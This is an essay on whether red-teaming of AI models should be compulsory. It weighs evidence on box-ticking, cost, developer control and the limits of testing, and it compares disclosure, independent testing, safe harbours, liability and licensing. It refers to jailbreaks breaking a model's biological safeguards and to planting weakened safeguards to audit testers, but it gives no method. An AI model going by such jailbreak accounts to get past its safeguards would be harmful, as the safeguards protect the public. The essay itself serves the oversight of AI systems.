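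Rules about outcomes are hard to write because somebody has to measure the outcome. OpenAI acknowledged that red-teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. A regulator that set a maximum attack success rate would also have to specify the attacks, the number of tries and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, which would prescribe much of the method. A measure based on expert hours is less tied to a method, but AISI's automated jailbreaks are already making it less reliable.

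### Compulsion and box-ticking

The best evidence that compulsory tests turn into box-ticking comes from *Organization Matters*, which is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. One of them, an outside expert who had tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said her employer would not be the least compliant company in AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She explained that the company put shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

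Her reasoning would make sense anywhere regulators punish only the worst offender. But the sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts, and more than half of the red-teamers had less than a year's experience. Chinese regulation also puts unusual weight on forbidden words and political content. The interviews are useful for identifying ways that testing can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often it does at OpenAI or Google.

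Supporters of a mandate can point out that many of the failures in the study had little to do with regulators. Eleven participants described red-teaming that started only after engineers had built the software, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the attackers should let the defenders win. Another team found it could get into a weather-forecasting system and pause its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

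These companies' testing was perfunctory even without a law requiring it. The engineer's remark also suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem, since a company has no reason to aim for second-worst if the regulator will fine the second-worst company too.

### Secrecy and cost

Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisations hold back their red-teaming results partly for fear of helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, but a much weaker one to withhold the rest of what the researchers want reported: the time, money and computing the exercise used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. They also want companies to identify important risks that testers knowingly left out. Disclosing those gaps might give attackers a hint, but they can learn much the same by trying a few prompts.

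Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. In a hypothetical case from Ofcom, a social media service spends 143 person-days testing a new chatbot with 10,000 prompts for content that promotes eating disorders. At an illustrative rate of $1,000 a day, that would cost $143,000 for one kind of harm, excluding computing and any fixes. If a law required tests for ten kinds at the same cost each, the total would be about 14 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million and 0.14 per cent for one with $1 billion. Ofcom expects the cost to fall with practice.

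A threshold can spare small companies the expense of red-teaming, as California's $500 million revenue line does. The expense also matters less for companies that can afford to train frontier models. Ofcom cites reports that about 50 experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 at roughly $100 an hour, which comes to between $50,000 and $200,000. But an exempt small company can still release a capable open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

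### What the developer still decides

Supporters of a mandate argue that a voluntary system leaves too much to the company being tested. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models whether or not developers agreed, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws.

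Demanding government standards goes further than demanding audits, because an independent auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its own policy, however weak that policy is. The letter leaves open the difficult questions of who would choose the auditor and what would happen to a model that failed.

One reply to the complaint that developers don't have to test their models is that Europe already requires it, and a company that sells worldwide may find it easier to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Speakers at the Carnegie Mellon University workshop expected European rules to have some influence of this kind. This is reasonable to expect for a product like ChatGPT, but not when a developer keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

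The developer also usually chooses the testers, what they test and how long they have. Defenders say that the developer knows the model best and that outsiders can't do much without its help. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards supports this view, because it depended on prototypes and internal rules that only OpenAI could supply. But a mandate could keep that cooperation while preventing the developer from picking a lenient tester or giving a capable one only three days.

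Developers don't have to delay a release because of what red-teaming finds. Feffer and colleagues observe that, because of conflicting interests, internal teams may never recommend blocking a launch, while external teams more willing to recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. Experts told Ofcom that some companies were so eager to deploy that they skipped fixing the problems found. Announced fixes may also fail. Ofcom cites research by NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard still produced as many false narratives five months after their developers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards.

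Companies rush partly because they compete. A company that waits a month to repair a flaw may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Senator Ted Cruz counters that American companies are also racing Chinese developers, who would not be bound by an American rule. He objected to Mark Warner's bill partly because he thought it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department.

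Cruz's objection is strong against a review with no time limit, but much weaker against one of a few weeks. AISI estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If the 45 days of government access in Warner's bill were added in full to a developer's normal schedule, they would use up between a fifth and three-eighths of that lead. But much of the testing could overlap with the developer's final checks, and the company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

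### "Security theater" and what tests miss

The most quoted criticism of red-teaming is Feffer and colleagues' phrase "security theater". They were criticising the presentation of red-teaming as a solution to every possible risk, and did not mean that the practice is worthless. In all six exercises they examined, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

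None of the six led to a decision not to release the model. A developer that has repaired a flaw may have good reason to go ahead, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had repaired it. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could turn into "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without disclosing what it found or fixed.

Their six cases came from a search of public reports and involved models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they describe an earlier period. Some of the criticism is now out of date. SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a corrected version, and both published accounts. OpenAI has also halted a rollout over safety concerns. Other parts of the criticism still hold, because developers have no common reporting format, and OpenAI's account of the four organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra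 omits how many people took part and for how long.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of harm they dealt with. Sixty-nine dealt with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that nobody would accept in any setting, such as leaks of private information. A law that required "red-teaming" without specifying which harms to test for would let companies concentrate on whichever kind they found easier.

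Testing the model can also miss faults outside the model. Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from the decision to build it to its retirement, and want people to challenge the plans at every stage. At the first stage, for example, a red team would ask whether the problem needed AI at all. A legal duty to do this would be hard to enforce, because an official can more easily check that a test took place than judge whether a planning meeting was sceptical enough.

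Their narrower point, that testers should attack the whole product, as AISI did at OpenAI, is easier to turn into law. But the European, Californian and New York duties on frontier models apply to the model's developer. If a school supplier builds a tutoring app on that model, a thorough test of the model may reveal little about the app. Ofcom reports that companies in the supplier's position often run their own tests, which matter most when the developer hasn't shared its full results.

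In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) doubt that any amount of testing can provide the guarantee that governments want. They borrow their argument from ordinary software, where a program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions can run in more than a billion ways, so testers try a sample and predict how the rest will behave. A language model accepts almost any text, so testers can try a far smaller proportion of the possibilities. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies' safety practices make up for the missing guarantee partly by managing public unease about commercial AI.

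Red-teaming may catch only some faults, which counts against any claim that a mandate would make AI safe. This limit counts much less against a mandate meant to reduce risk, because an incomplete test can still be worth requiring. But it is a reason to worry about official approval, since people may trust a test more once the law requires it, even if the test hasn't improved.

### Six remedies

"Mandate" covers several quite different policies, and a safe harbour for outside researchers should be considered alongside them as a less burdensome alternative. The table shows how each would affect coverage (which developers' models are tested), quality, consequence (whether findings change what companies release) and visibility (what outsiders can check).

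| Remedy | Coverage | Quality | Consequence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | Exposes companies that don't test | Little direct effect | Public pressure | Good |
| Compulsory independent testing | Good | Depends on access and on who picks the tester | None without a rule on failures | Good only if results are public |
| Government testing | Good if compulsory | Strong on classified subjects, limited by staff | None without power to block | Usually poor |
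| Safe harbour | Mostly released products | Adds testers the developer didn't choose | Publicity | Good |
| Liability | Wide, but mostly after harm | Indirect incentive | Strong if damages are likely | Late, through court records |
| Licensing | Good | Only as good as the required test | Strong | Poor by itself |

Disclosure is the cheapest compulsory remedy and the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report. But a company can comply by reporting that it did very little red-teaming. Disclosure works best when customers or journalists care about what the company reports.

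Independent testing addresses that weakness, but it creates a conflict of interest if the developer hires and pays the tester. A regulator could assign testers from an approved list and set their fees, which would reduce the conflict without costing the public much. Finding enough qualified testers would still be difficult.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants compulsory testing before deployment for national security reasons, according to Roll Call. Government testers are well suited to that purpose because they can use classified knowledge of weapons and do not depend on fees from developers. They are less suited to informing customers. CAISI, for example, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not give the results.

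A safe harbour costs the government almost nothing. Ofcom found that the few independent tests by journalists and civil society groups had mostly been brief or narrow, partly because some developers prohibit outside testing. Protecting these testers could produce more and better tests of popular products. It would not help them get access to a model before release or require the developer to run its own tests.

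Liability lets companies choose their own methods, which addresses the concern that rules will go out of date. Senators have discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could therefore request this proof before anyone was hurt.

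However, liability can also discourage testing. If a red team reports a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the report becomes the best evidence for anyone who later sues. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to test too thoroughly. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating thorough testing and prompt repair as a defence, much as Colorado's abandoned law would have done, or by treating a failure to test as negligence.

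Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model. The closest proposal is the Senate draft that Stan describes, which would let officials block an unsafe model but wouldn't require their permission for release. If officials were too busy to finish a review, the developer could still release the model under the Senate draft, but not under a licensing system. Licensing is therefore safer when the regulator is slow, but it also places a much greater burden on developers and on people who would benefit from the model.

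### Passing with a poor test

A company could comply with many of these remedies by running a bad test. Suppose a law requires developers to red-team every frontier model for biological misuse and publish the result. A developer hires an outside firm for two days. The firm sends 300 single requests in English, using only well-known jailbreaks, and gets no prohibited help. The developer reports this truthfully and has obeyed the law. AISI's expert needed more than seven hours and a new method to break one leading model's biological safeguards, so a test like this would probably have missed that weakness.

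The value of such a pass depends on how likely the test was to catch a serious flaw. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has one. If the test would catch it 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 44 per cent. If the test would catch it 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. A law that treats both results as a pass gives companies an incentive to buy the cheaper test.

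Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested something similar to international standards for quality management. Certification of this kind may not help. It can show that a company has a procedure and follows it, but the developer in the example could have followed its procedure perfectly.

A better law would require evidence about how the test was run. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for each phase of an exercise. Before it starts, organisers would state how much risk they would accept. A company that had to do this would find it harder to explain away a bad result. During the exercise, organisers would consider whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary. IAPS recommends guidance on simulating attackers who are well funded, persistent and highly motivated. Following it would rule out a two-day exercise with familiar jailbreaks.

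A regulator could also test the outside firms. It could have the developer secretly weaken a safeguard in one of several versions of the model, then check whether the firm noticed. A firm that missed most of the planted faults would struggle to persuade anyone that its clean results meant much. People can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so a firm that was good at finding them might still miss a new one. The method would still catch the firm in the example, and it would cost far less than repeating every test.
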